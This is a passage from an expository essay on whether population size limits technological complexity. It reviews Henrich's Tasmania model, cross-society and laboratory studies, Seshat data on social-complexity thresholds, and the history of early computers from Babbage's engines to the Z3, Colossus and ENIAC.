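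His statistical comparison is less convincing. Henrich scored each hunter-gatherer people in a sample by adding up the parts in their most complex tool of each of four kinds, such as weapons and traps. Colder places had more complex tools, and temperature explained half of the variation. Given its climate, Tasmania should have scored about 27, but it scored 7. The Tiwi, who lived on islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, scored 6 instead of the predicted 15 or so. The people of Groote Eylandt, another northern island with the same temperature measure, had contact with the mainland and scored almost exactly as predicted.

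These cases fit Henrich's account, but he judged how isolated each people was after seeing its score. Without an independent measure of contact, he could have made almost any score fit. For example, the Andaman Islanders, who lived about 80 miles off the coast of Asia, had more complex tools than expected for their climate. Henrich proposes that they learned from visitors, and he cites a few mentions of the islands by Chinese, Japanese and Arab writers, which he admits is weak evidence.

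Later archaeology also complicates the story of decline. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay et al., 2019) summarises a review reporting that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but then made more complex things, including clothes and canoes. If that is right, the losses don't fit Henrich's model, in which the hardest skills are lost first. Isolation may still have slowed the arrival of new tools from the mainland, but that effect would not depend on a population threshold.

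### Comparing many societies

Tasmania is a single, extreme case, so we need to compare many small societies to see whether population and technology usually go together. Islands suit this well because the sea makes it fairly clear who belongs to each population. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared fishing and shellfish-gathering tools on Pacific islands around the time of early contact with Europeans. Smaller island populations had fewer and simpler tools. The range ran from Malekula, with about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, to Hawaii, with about 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people but only five and a half times as many kinds of tool.

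Collard and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found similar results among 40 small-scale groups of farmers and herders. Population accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in how many kinds of food-getting tool the groups had, and 39 per cent in the tools' total number of parts. The risk that food would run out made no clear difference once population was taken into account.

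Hunter-gatherers don't show the same pattern. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) conclude that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' culture depends most on environment, and that population size doesn't govern it. One common explanation, the *risk hypothesis*, is that people make more elaborate and effective tools where failing to catch food would be most dangerous. The Arctic is the standard example. Read and Andersson (2019), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, claim that all the data on hunter-gatherers' tools support the risk hypothesis and count against Henrich's model. They think the causation may even be reversed, with complex culture allowing people to live more densely.

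Archaeologists have used population to explain long periods without change in early stone tools, the burst of new tools and art in the Upper Palaeolithic (which began roughly 50,000 years ago), and the losses in Tasmania. Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argue that neither the models nor the data justify much confidence in these explanations. Read argues in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that the Tasmanian data and the fishing data from Oceania do not support Henrich's model.

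Supporters of the model reply that most of the negative studies counted only the members of a group, not everyone the group learns from. A band of 500 hunter-gatherers that regularly meets its neighbours may learn from tens of thousands of people. Kline and Boyd make this objection to two earlier studies that found no effect, both of which covered continental peoples and had no data on contact. The objection is sound, but it makes the model harder to test, because contact between past peoples is difficult to measure.

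*Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) uses models to show that the effective population can be well below the number of people in contact if many of them copy the same few teachers. A network with a few very well-connected people also lowers the effective number, while one made of close clusters with some long-distance links tends to raise it. Two peoples of equal size could therefore support different technology because they organise learning differently.

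Models also differ on how strongly population affects technology. In Henrich's model, technology depends on the logarithm of population, so it rises slowly as population grows. In *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017), people make new inventions by combining old ones, and groups in contact can combine what each has invented separately, so small changes in population have disproportionately large effects on the number of inventions. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, find that population matters much less under a definition of complexity from the economist Herbert Simon. They add that existing evidence can't show which definition is right.

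Larger populations therefore seem to have more tools among Pacific islanders and small farming societies, but the link looks weak or absent among hunter-gatherers. None of these comparisons has found a population size below which toolkits suddenly collapse.

### Experiments with small groups

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of climate because the researcher decides how many people each participant can learn from. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 men play a computer game in which they made a simple arrowhead or a more complex fishing net. Everyone first saw how to make both and could then learn from others in their group. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved their designs more often and were more likely to keep both tools in use.

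Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) varied the number of teachers instead. In one experiment, people learned to use image-editing software from either one or five members of the previous "generation" of participants. Over ten generations, skill improved only when learners had five teachers. A second experiment began with people trained as experts in tying knots. Skill fell in both conditions, but faster when each learner had only one teacher. The decline resembles what Henrich thinks happened in Tasmania, but took much less time.

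By contrast, Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen (2010) found no benefit from larger groups when people copied and improved one another's paper aeroplanes. Fay and colleagues let participants see the planes of one, two or four predecessors. Those with more predecessors saw a wider variety of planes, including better ones, but flight distances increased over the generations only among people who saw a single predecessor's plane. That group did about as well as people who worked alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that participants with several planes to study had too much to remember and so copied less selectively.

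The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Anyone can fold a paper plane, throw it and try again, so individual practice may help more than having a choice of teachers. A participant who has forgotten one step in making a net can't easily work it out alone. Henrich's model is about skills like net-making, which people learn mostly by copying others. Fay and colleagues' result is still a reason for caution about the model, which assumes that learners can always recognise and use the best example. That becomes harder as examples multiply.

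Small groups can still test the model to some extent, because it depends on the logarithm of N. Going from one learner to 16 has the same effect as going from 1,000 to 16,000. But 16 learners can sustain a difficulty of only about 3.3, well below the values Henrich needs for Tasmania. The experiments also last hours rather than lifetimes. *Complexity and technological evolution* adds that Derex's experiment tests how people maintain a simple or complex technology, not whether they go on to develop more complex ones.

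### From spears to computers

One person could make almost any of the tools in these studies from start to finish, but nobody could make a modern computer alone. Read and Andersson, who reject Henrich's model, accept that population matters when the "support system" behind a technology requires many people. Computers' need for many people is a stronger reason to expect a minimum population than the Tasmanian evidence, and it doesn't depend on who is right about bone tools.

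If Henrich's mechanism does apply, a population that divides its labour needs more people to sustain crafts of the same difficulty. A thousand people who all learn the same craft can sustain one with a difficulty of about 7.5. If they split into ten crafts with 100 learners each, they can sustain ten skills, but none harder than about 5.2. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* reaches a similar conclusion from a model of specialist guilds. Specialisation can increase the number of tools a population has, but it also makes each tool more likely to be lost, because fewer people know how to make it.

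The earlier worked example assumed 10,000 specialties with 500 people each, and so needed a population of 100 million. In Henrich's model, 500 learners are enough to maintain a skill with a difficulty of about 6.8. If the average specialty had a difficulty of 6, the required population would fall to about 45 million, and if it had a difficulty of 9, it would rise to about 910 million. Nobody knows the value for grinding lenses or purifying silicon, so the formula can't give a minimum population for computers. But it shows that how well people pass on each skill could matter as much as how many skills there are.

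Writing is the biggest difference between Tasmania and an industrial society. A manual, a drawing with exact measurements or a machine that repeats the same movement makes copying more accurate and so reduces α. If that cut a skill's difficulty from 9 to 4.5, the number of learners required would fall from 4,550 to about 50. One reader of Farrell's post on Tasmania and industrial civilisation made a similar objection, that a literate society has nearly all its useful knowledge on paper. Another pointed out that the first person to build a machine had no manual to follow.

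Other readers thought this underestimated how much people know without writing it down. One said that two factories with the same plans and equipment can differ greatly in output and quality if their workers have no contact. Another replied that the first builder of a machine already had suppliers and other experts nearby, and had to work out only one new thing at a time. These are opinions from a blog, but the Tasmanian evidence doesn't rule out the problem they describe. A small society with a complete library might recover one lost skill fairly easily but be unable to recover thousands at once.

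## Statistical comparisons of past societies

A society that keeps thousands of skills in use also has to feed, pay and coordinate the people who have them. Island peoples and laboratory groups did little of this, but ancient states collected taxes, kept accounts and appointed officials. Archaeologists and historians know roughly when many of these states began doing so. Comparing them can show whether organisational capacity grew along with population, and which grew first.

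### The Seshat databank

Much of this work uses *Seshat: Global History Databank*, a collection of coded information about past societies. Its builders divided the world into ten regions and chose three areas in each, roughly 100 kilometres across: one where centralised states appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between. For each area, research assistants working with historians and archaeologists described the *polity* (an independent political unit of any size, from a village to an empire) in control at the turn of every century. Iceland, for example, has four data points. Those for 1000, 1100 and 1200 describe the Icelandic Commonwealth, and the one for 1300 describes the foreign kingdom that ruled the island by then.

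*Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) analysed 414 of these data points, covering 285 polities. It combined 51 variables, such as whether a polity had professional judges, into nine measures. Four describe scale: population, territory, the size of the largest settlement and the number of levels in the hierarchy. The others describe government, infrastructure, writing, specialised texts and money.

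All nine measures were correlated with one another, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.88. Turchin and colleagues had expected the scale measures to rise and fall together, but thought the other five might vary separately.

They also tested whether the pattern held across the world. They left out one region at a time, used the other nine to estimate how each measure depends on the rest, and predicted the values in the omitted region. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. With all regions combined, scores ranged from 0.53 for government and for money to 0.84 for population. The typical score was 0.91 in North America but only 0.08 in Southeast Asia, where just eight data points were complete.

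### Reducing nine measures to two

*Principal component analysis* describes many related measurements with fewer numbers. Suppose a tailor measures the height, arm length and leg length of a thousand customers. Tall people usually have long arms and legs, so one number for overall size would give the tailor most of the information. A second number could record how long someone's legs are for their size.

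The method puts every measure on a common scale, with an average of zero and the same spread, and looks for the weighted sum

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

that varies most from one society to another. Here z₁ to z₉ are the nine measures, and w₁ to w₉ are weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the *first component*. The *second component* is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

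In Seshat, the first component accounts for 77.2 per cent of the variation in the nine measures and the second for 6.0 per cent. The table gives each measure's *loading*, which is its correlation with the component. Squaring a loading gives the share of that measure's variation that the component accounts for. The first component accounts for 0.93², or 86 per cent, of the variation in population.

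| Measure | What it records | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | People in the polity | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Territory | Area it controls | 0.85 | −0.35 |
| Capital | People in the largest settlement | 0.89 | −0.27 |
| Hierarchy | Levels of administration, army, religion and settlement | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| Government | Professional officials, soldiers and judges | 0.88 | 0.09 |
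| Infrastructure | Public structures and facilities | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Writing | Writing and record-keeping | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Texts | Specialised literature, such as history and philosophy | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Money | Most advanced form of money in use | 0.80 | 0.28 |

Every measure rises with the first component, so Turchin and colleagues treat it as a single scale of social complexity. The second component contrasts measures of size with the other measures. Among societies at the same overall level of complexity, those with high scores on the second component have more writing, texts and money, while those with low scores are larger but keep few records.

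### The two thresholds

Turchin and colleagues paid little attention to the second component because it accounts for so little of the variation. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, used the same data to examine how the second component changes as the first rises. They show with an artificial example why this might matter. If points lie along a gentle wave, a straight line through the middle can account for 98 per cent of their variation without showing the wave.

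They averaged the second-component scores of all the data points within a narrow range of the first component, then repeated this as they moved the range along by half a unit at a time. The average fell at first, began to rise when the first component reached about −2.5, and fell again after about −0.5. (Zero is the average for the whole sample, and scores run from about −6 to 4.) So societies grew mostly in size at first, then mostly in writing, texts and money, and then mostly in size again.

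Shin and colleagues call the turning point near −2.5 the *Scale Threshold*. Beyond it, a society's ability to handle information improves faster than its size grows. They call the turning point near −0.5 the *Information Threshold*, after which a society has good enough records and money to grow much larger.

Upper Egypt, the southern part of the Nile valley, was near the Scale Threshold in about 3600 BC. The Paris Basin was near it in about 400 BC, and Iceland and the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico were near it in about AD 1000. Iceland then had an official called the law-speaker, and Icelanders did not write down their laws for more than another century. Susiana, in what is now south-western Iran, was near the Information Threshold in about 3000 BC, and Upper Egypt was near it in about 2100 BC. By then a much larger Egyptian kingdom had broken up, so a society near a threshold may be shrinking.

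The Kansai region of Japan shows what crossing the Information Threshold could involve. It scored −0.57 on the first component in AD 400, 0.20 in 500 and 1.64 in 600. By 600 it had a palace, a national treasury, and a script and system of public finance modelled on China's. Its dominant clan also controlled far more land than before. Its rulers had borrowed much of this, so the region did not need to be large enough to invent writing.

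*Social Scale and Collective Computation* (Kohler, Bird and Wolpert, 2022) gives population figures for polities near each threshold. Near the Scale Threshold, the median population was about 23,000 and the mean 48,000. Near the Information Threshold, the median was 87,000 and the mean 300,000. The largest settlements averaged 5,400 to 9,400 people near the Scale Threshold and 7,000 to 14,000 near the Information Threshold, so the two ranges overlap.

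Seshat's records for each area end just before it industrialised, typically in 1800 or 1900, so none of these figures is a minimum population for building computers. At most, they support the general claim that societies needed better organisation to keep growing.

### Why size and records might depend on each other

A state that relies on writing must pay for scribes, schools to train them and archives. Much of this cost is fixed, so a large population can afford it more easily than a small one. Larger societies also need records more, because a king with thousands of taxpayers can't remember who owes what, as people in a village can. According to the anthropologist Jack Goody, whom Kohler and colleagues cite, the earliest writing in Mesopotamia was for bookkeeping rather than for myths or rituals. Spoken messages also become less accurate as they pass from person to person. Thucydides describes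 an Athenian commander in Sicily who sent home a letter because he feared that messengers would garble his report.

Some evidence supports the idea that societies grow before their information systems advance. In a study that Shin and colleagues summarise in their *Supplementary Information*, Turchin used conditions in earlier centuries to predict how advanced a polity's information systems would be. The best predictor was how advanced those systems had already been. Shared language history, money and population also improved the prediction, and polities with larger populations tended to have more advanced information systems later.

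Turchin and colleagues point out that people in Italy had information systems such as writing, texts and coins before Rome's great expansion, and kept them after the empire fell. They suggest that keeping these systems makes it easier for a large state to form again.

Shin and colleagues speculate that some societies collapsed because their record-keeping never caught up with their size, but say Seshat is too small to test this. Kohler and colleagues propose a more direct test of the thresholds. If poor information systems hold growth back, growth should slow before each major improvement in these systems and speed up afterwards. As far as they knew in 2022, nobody had run this test.

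### How firm the turning points are

With nine measures on a common scale, each accounts for a ninth, or 11 per cent, of the total variation. The second component accounts for only 6 per cent, about half as much as a single measure. Shin and colleagues reply that the percentages ignore the order in which societies developed, and that they are unreliable because the data form two separate clusters. That is a good reason to examine the second component, but it doesn't show that the turning points are real. Shin and colleagues found them mainly by inspecting graphs, and some of the averages between the two thresholds use only about 20 data points, several of which may describe the same place in successive centuries.

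The two clusters, one near −4 on the first component and the other near 2, can appear without societies coming in two stable types, simple and complex, and passing quickly from one to the other. Shin and colleagues produced similar clusters with a simulation that assumed no stable types. They divided the first component into ten steps and estimated how often societies moved between steps in 500 years. They then started each simulated area where its records begin and moved it at random at the estimated rates. The records for most areas begin with simple societies, which helps explain the cluster at the low end. When the simulated areas started evenly along the scale, that cluster became much smaller.

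Kohler and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2020 paper, accept that these starting points strongly affect the data below the Scale Threshold. They add that averaging along the second component instead of the first would give a different graph. They call the thresholds tentative and a "framing device" for further questions.

The scoring scales could also create part of the pattern. Seshat scores money from 0 for none to 6 for paper currency. A society with paper currency can't score higher even if its banks become more sophisticated, but its population can keep rising, so growth in size would appear to take over. Shin and colleagues mention such ceilings as a possible reason the most complex societies look so alike. Ceilings are a less convincing explanation for the turning point at −0.5, since Susiana reached that level more than two thousand years before anyone minted coins. Even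 below the ceiling, the scales affect which measure seems to grow faster. Seshat records population as a logarithm, so growth from 1,000 to 10,000 people counts as much as growth from one million to ten million, and nobody can say how many extra people are equivalent to a move from precious metals to foreign coins.

Shin and colleagues describe the thresholds as "elastic and porous frontiers", so they are not thresholds in the strict sense.

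### Missing data and disputed codes

Turchin and colleagues were missing 3,700 of the roughly 21,000 values they needed. They estimated each missing value from the polity's other characteristics and added a random error, because leaving out every incomplete data point would have discarded nearly half the sample, mostly the small, early societies. They repeated this 20 times to see how much the results varied, and the first component's share of the variation hardly changed.

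This method fills gaps in the data by using the links between characteristics, and researchers then use the filled-in data to study those same links. But the filled-in values can't have created the strong overall correlation, because Turchin and colleagues used only the 203 data points with complete information when they tested whether one region could be predicted from the others. Errors matter more for the second component because it is small, although Shin and colleagues found that the uncertainty about each polity was small compared with the differences between polities.

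*History by the numbers?* (Tosh, Ferguson and Seoighe, 2018) objected to these estimates and recommended that researchers set plausible ranges by hand. It also recommended including population density among the measures, and argued that the second component would probably have been larger if the data had covered farming intensity and urbanisation. *Reply to Tosh et al*, by Currie, Turchin and colleagues, answered that manual guesses would introduce hidden assumptions. It argued that the size of the largest settlement already reflects urbanisation, and that density means little for an empire whose people live mostly in a few cities. The reply defends the single scale of complexity better than it defends the thresholds, which depend on exactly how much information the second component contains.

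A later dispute concerned a different paper, in which Seshat researchers argued that complex societies came before belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. Edward Slingerland and colleagues criticised how the project used research assistants and experts, and how it divided history into periods. Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*, defended the data. The researchers retracted the paper in 2021, after others showed that its conclusion depended on treating missing evidence of such gods as evidence that people didn't believe in them. The complexity measures don't rely on that assumption, but the retraction shows how much the treatment of missing data can affect a result.

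### Societies that fit badly

Only six of the 30 areas are in the Americas, and most societies there stayed below the Scale Threshold. Cahokia, a large settlement near present-day St Louis, came closest without crossing it, at −2.57 in AD 1200. Shin and colleagues think the lack of animals able to carry people or heavy loads kept American societies small, so they had little need for writing.

The Inca empire is the exception. It passed the Information Threshold, with a score of 0.02 in 1500, but scored −2.26 on the second component, meaning it had very little writing or money for its size. The Inca instead kept records on knotted cords called khipu. The anthropologist Steven Wernke, whose work Kohler and colleagues discuss, argues that Seshat undervalues the khipu because its coding is based on the assumption that writing represents speech. If he is right, the Inca fit the theory better,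 but Seshat's measure of information is biased towards European and Asian methods. If not, a large empire managed without the information systems that it supposedly needed.

Kohler and colleagues asked specialists to check the theory against other societies, including several outside the original sample. The Tripolye settlements of Ukraine and Moldova, from about 4100 to 3600 BC, had up to 15,000 inhabitants each but no writing or money. They later collapsed, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that poor information systems were the cause. The Classic Maya had elaborate writing in small polities, a combination that Shin and colleagues had suggested might be impossible. In a comparison of 30 Mesoamerican cases, Gary Feinman and David Carballo found only a weak link between size and how elaborate writing was, and most of that link was due to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan.

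Classical Athens was also small for its achievements. The historian Ian Morris attributes them partly to the dense network of Greek states around it. Kohler and colleagues similarly suggest that Maya polities might fit the theory if researchers counted the population of the whole network. This fits the idea that the connected population matters more than borders. But counting whole networks also makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers can enlarge the network whenever a polity looks too small.

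Kohler and colleagues conclude that the regional cases fit the theory "more or less well", while a statistical check by Laura Ellyson clearly supported it only for societies below the Scale Threshold. They also consider that information systems may limit growth continuously rather than at two particular points. A society would then need better organisation at every stage of growth, with no particular population at which the need begins. Feinman and Carballo identify four jumps in size in Mesoamerica, each of which followed or coincided with new ways of communicating.

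### A smooth relationship

Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues (2026), in *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies*, a preprint, model this kind of continuous growth. As farming becomes more intensive, people live closer together and meet more strangers, so formal rules have to replace personal acquaintance. The model predicts that

territory ∝ N^(5/6) and social complexity ∝ N^(1/6)

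where N is the polity's population and ∝ means "is proportional to". Ten times as many people should therefore occupy about 6.8 times as much land and have about 1.5 times as much social complexity. A millionfold increase in population should raise complexity only tenfold. Sandeford and colleagues report that data on hundreds of polities support both predictions.

These equations have no population size at which the relationship changes. An increase from 48,000 people to 300,000, the mean populations near Shin and colleagues' two thresholds, would raise complexity by about 36 per cent, and the same proportional increase would have the same effect at any size. The two results can both be true, since a smooth overall trend can include small departures from it. But the smooth trend is not evidence for a minimum population for complex organisation.

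A correlation between size and organisation also does not show that one causes the other. In a 2013 model by Turchin, Currie and others, war is the main cause of large states, because competition favours institutions that hold many people together. The model accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in where such states appeared in Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BC and AD 1500. When it left out the spread of military technology such as chariots and cavalry, it accounted for only 16 per cent. War could have driven the growth of both armies and the records of the taxes that paid for them.

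### Societies as computing systems

Wolpert and Harper (2025), in *The Computational Power of a Human Society*, think that measures like Seshat's leave out something more basic. They compare these measures to grading digital computers as strong, moderate or weak, which doesn't show what the machines compute. They see a society as a kind of computer that takes in energy and information, processes them using knowledge that earlier generations have stored in its culture, and acts on its surroundings. People get the energy by farming, burning fuel and so on, and a society can grow if it gets more energy than it needs to keep running.

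Wolpert and Harper propose measuring how much information a society holds by counting its occupations. They treat an occupation as a set of programs for dealing with other people and with the environment. A potter, for example, knows how to find clay, fire a kiln and bargain with customers. A society with more occupations can do a greater variety of things. Counting occupations is more relevant to the argument about computers than Seshat's measures are, because that argument depends on how many specialties a society can support.

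Wolpert and Harper's proposal also addresses a weakness of Seshat for studying modern technology. They note that its designers did not intend it to explain industrial societies, and that many regions reached their highest complexity hundreds or even thousands of years ago. An ancient empire can therefore score about as high as a much later state with many more kinds of specialist. A count of occupations could tell the two apart. However, Wolpert and Harper describe their paper as exploratory and expect later work to revise or even replace its ideas.

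## What it took to build the first computers

By 1820, Britain had professional officials, banks, paper money and many more occupations than any ancient empire, but nobody built a working programmable computer for another 120 years. The failed and partly successful attempts of that period help show what was missing, because some of the people involved had money, talent and excellent workshops.

### Babbage's Difference Engine

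Navigators, astronomers and insurers depended on printed mathematical tables, which were full of mistakes. Swade's *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* reports that forty volumes picked at random contained 3,700 acknowledged errors. In 1821, the English mathematician Charles Babbage began planning a machine that would calculate and print tables automatically.

Babbage later explained the idea by describing an earlier project that had used people, which *Georg Scheutz and the First Printing Calculator* (Merzbach, 1977) recounts. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had to produce a huge set of tables, and took the idea of dividing the work from Adam Smith's account of pin-making. Five or six distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight others calculated the starting values, and 60 to 80 people who only had to add and subtract did the rest. Babbage thought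 a machine could replace this last group.

Addition is enough to extend such tables because their entries grow in a regular pattern. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences always increase by 2. Adding 2 to 7 gives 9, and adding 9 to 16 gives the next square, 25. Babbage's *difference engine* would do these sums with columns of toothed wheels, one wheel for each digit.

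The government paid for most of the work. By the time Babbage's engineer, Joseph Clement, received his last payment in 1834, the engine had cost £17,470, enough to buy 22 steam locomotives. Clement had made about 12,000 of the design's roughly 25,000 parts. Swade (2000) says in *The building of a time machine* that the project had no budget or completion date, and that nobody ever settled how much the Treasury would contribute. Babbage and Clement quarrelled over compensation for moving Clement's workshop closer to Babbage's house. Clement quit in 1833, and construction never resumed, according to the Computer History Museum's *Joseph Clement*. The government formally gave up in 1842, partly because George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, had called the engine worthless.

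Most histories blamed Babbage's failure on Victorian workshops, which they assumed could not cut metal accurately enough. Doron Swade, a curator at the Science Museum in London, tested this by building Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2, designed between 1847 and 1849. His colleagues measured surviving parts made by Clement and found that he could repeat a part to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch. The museum used modern machine tools but made nothing more precisely than Clement could have. Babbage's drawings contained mistakes, including a mechanism for carrying tens that could not have worked, and the team corrected them using only techniques available to him. After months of jamming, the engine completed its first full calculation in November 1991. It had about 4,000 parts and cost just under £300,000, not counting the printer, which the museum added in 2002.

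The reconstruction is strong evidence that precision did not stop Babbage. It can't show that a Victorian workshop would have finished the engine at a price anyone would pay, because computer-controlled machines made many of the parts. Even those parts were not interchangeable, so engineers had to adjust them by hand. Babbage's workmen would have had to make the same adjustments for a first engine with several times as many parts.

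Engineers' working methods were a more serious obstacle. Swade (1999) explained in a Stanford University talk, *Babbage Difference Engine #2*, that workshops had no common standards. Two lathes in the same room could cut different screw threads, so a nut from one would not fit a bolt from the other. Babbage therefore had to rely on a single maker, Clement, who produced about 11,000 parts in ten years. The museum used 46 subcontractors, who made 4,000 parts in six months, about seven times Clement's rate.

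Relying on one maker also meant that a single quarrel could end Babbage's project, because he had no network of suppliers to turn to. The museum had such a network in June 1990, when the engineering company that was about to sign the main contract went bankrupt. The museum hired the company's two engineers the next day and posted orders to the component makers that afternoon.

Babbage's project did help to create one. He recalled that Clement had started with one good lathe in a small front kitchen and ended up with a converted chapel full of tools worth several thousand pounds. *Ideas Embodied in Metal* (Schaffer, 2019) describes how experience on the engine helped workmen get the best jobs elsewhere. One of them was Joseph Whitworth, who worked for Clement in 1830 and 1831. A decade later, Whitworth proposed the standard screw threads that British industry later adopted.

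A finished difference engine would have been a calculator that did one fixed task. By 1834 Babbage had conceived a programmable computer, the Analytical Engine. It was designed to take instructions from punched cards, like those that controlled patterns on a Jacquard loom, and to choose its next step based on an earlier result. According to Swade, even the smallest version would have been 20 to 30 feet long and 15 feet high. Babbage never seriously tried to build a complete one, so the museum's success with a simpler machine does not show whether anyone in his century could have built a computer.

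### A cheaper engine in Sweden

Georg Scheutz, a Stockholm printer and journalist, read about Babbage's machine in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1834. He was neither a mathematician nor an engineer, but he made a rough model from wood, wire and cardboard. His teenage son Edvard, a student at the Technological Institute, started on a metal version in the summer of 1837 and improved it in a workshop at home, using simple hand tools and a primitive lathe. By 1843, they had a small machine that calculated and printed.

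Finding money took them longer than building the model. The Swedish government refused a request for 10,000 riksdollar in 1844, because the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences would not promise that the benefits would justify the cost. In 1851 the Scheutzes asked for a third as much. The academy now supported them, noting that the sum was less than 1 per cent of what England had spent on Babbage. Parliament agreed to pay, but only once the machine worked, so a group of publishers, scientists and politicians guaranteed the money until then. J. W. Bergström's engineering works in Stockholm provided space, equipment and skilled help, and the full-size engine was ready in October 1853.

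The grant understates the cost, since father and son had worked without state support for about 14 years. Their engine was also less ambitious than Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2, handling 15 digits and four levels of differences rather than 31 digits and seven levels. *P. G. Scheutz and Edvard Scheutz* (1947) reports that their first engine worked perfectly from the start. A second, built in London, was temperamental. The Computer History Museum's *Georg & Edvard Scheutz* attributes this to the lack of Babbage's devices for preventing errors, so some of Babbage's extra expense would have gone toward reliability.

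Sweden, which then had about 3.5 million people, finished a difference engine before Britain, which had about 21 million. But Merzbach notes that Sweden took much of its technical knowledge from England, and Scheutz spent years publishing translations of foreign engineering journals. The London firm of Bryan Donkin, which had supplied parts for Babbage's engine, brought Scheutz's machine to England to find a buyer.

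Few people wanted a Scheutz engine. The Dudley Observatory in Albany, New York, bought the first for £1,000 and hardly used it. Britain's General Register Office used the second for a set of life-expectancy tables in 1864, but it didn't save the money officials had hoped for. Both Scheutzes died bankrupt. The Linda Hall Library's *Pehr Georg Scheutz* calls this lack of interest baffling, since the machines worked and others could easily have improved them. Part of the reason may be that human calculators were cheap and one engine could produce far more tables than anyone needed. Scheutz himself once thought a single engine would be enough for the whole world.

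### Three wartime machines

Konrad Zuse, a structural engineer at the Henschel aircraft works in Berlin, left his job in 1935 and built a programmable calculating machine, the Z1, in his parents' apartment. Its switches were mechanical imitations of telephone relays (Rojas, 2016, *The Design Principles of Konrad Zuse's Mechanical Computers*). So an amateur with little money could make a programmable machine without electrical switches, but the Z1 was unreliable. For his next machine, the Z2, Zuse got 800 old relays from telephone companies, according to a family account in EPE Magazine.

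The Z2 impressed Germany's aeronautics research institute, which wanted help with aircraft calculations. In a leaflet from the town of Hünfeld, which houses the Zuse museum, Zuse's son Horst says the institute gave his father 25,000 reichsmarks for the Z3. Zuse built it with some friends between 1939 and 1941, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *Konrad Zuses Z3 in Detail*. He showed it to scientists on 12 May 1941. It read its program from perforated film, stored 64 numbers, and took about three seconds to multiply two of them. It had no instruction for jumping to another part of the program, so it could only run straight through or repeat a single loop. Even so, *The Reconstructions of Konrad Zuse's Z3 Computer* (Rojas, 2026) says historians generally regard it as the first working, freely programmable, fully automatic binary computer.

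Relays solved several of Babbage's problems. A relay contact is either open or closed, which suits binary arithmetic and avoids having to stop a ten-position wheel in the right place. Carrying tens was also difficult in a mechanical calculator because it took a lot of force. Adding 1 to 99,999 moves every wheel, and in older machines all the force came from the wheel at the end. Babbage got round this with an elaborate mechanism that carried the digits in a separate step. In a relay machine, each switch draws its own power from the electricity supply, so a long chain of carries needs no extra force. Most importantly, telephone companies already needed huge numbers of reliable relays that a technician could replace without filing them to fit.

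In Britain, Tommy Flowers designed Colossus to help break the German army's most secret teleprinter messages. He worked at the research station of the Post Office, which ran Britain's telephones, and had spent much of the 1930s trying out vacuum tubes in telephone exchanges. Codebreakers doubted that a machine with more than a thousand tubes could run for long without a failure, but Flowers knew from experience that tubes lasted well if operators left them on. He and about 50 colleagues took 11 months to design and build the first Colossus. It was electronic and could be partly programmed with switches and plugs, but it could not do general calculations.

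The US Army paid for ENIAC to calculate artillery firing tables. John Mauchly and Presper Eckert designed it at the University of Pennsylvania with about a dozen engineers, helped by technicians and wirers. Unlike the Z3, it could run different steps depending on its earlier results, and it was about a thousand times faster. Users programmed it by rearranging cables and setting switches, which could take days.

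| Machine | In use | People | Cost | Parts from existing industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 1941 | Zuse and a few friends | 25,000 to 50,000 reichsmarks | 2,000 to 2,600 relays of the kind used in telephone exchanges; film for the program |
| Colossus | 1944 | About 50 | No agreed figure | About 1,600 vacuum tubes; telephone switches; teleprinter tape |
| ENIAC | 1945 | About a dozen engineers, plus technicians and wirers | About $487,000 | About 18,000 vacuum tubes; punched-card reader and punch from IBM |

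Horst Zuse's *Z3* gives higher figures for the Z3's cost and number of relays than Google Arts & Culture does. The lower cost matches the institute's grant, so it may leave out what Konrad Zuse and his friends contributed themselves. EBSCO describes his helpers as volunteers, whose time would not appear in either cost figure.

The Z3's 50,000 reichsmarks was about $20,000 at the official pre-war exchange rate, so ENIAC cost at least 24 times as much. The army reported that ENIAC took 200,000 hours of work, equivalent to 40 people working 2,000 hours a year for two and a half years. A village could have supplied that labour, but not the vacuum tubes, which a whole industry had taken decades to learn to make. American factories made roughly 100 million tubes a year around 1940, mostly for radios. ENIAC used about 0.02 per cent of that number, so the project could treat them as a minor purchase.

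Babbage's design team was as small as Zuse's, but almost every part had to come from one workshop that was still inventing its tools. By Zuse's time, factories that made parts for other customers had done most of the work on a computer before the project began. Later builders have also relied on industry, and a small group can rebuild the Z3 if it can buy suitable switches. Rojas describes a full-size reconstruction that Horst Zuse began in 2008, with about 2,500 standard industrial relays. A Swiss team that built another between 2021 and 2024 had trouble finding relays with two coils, which the original had often used, so it substituted an ordinary relay and two diodes.

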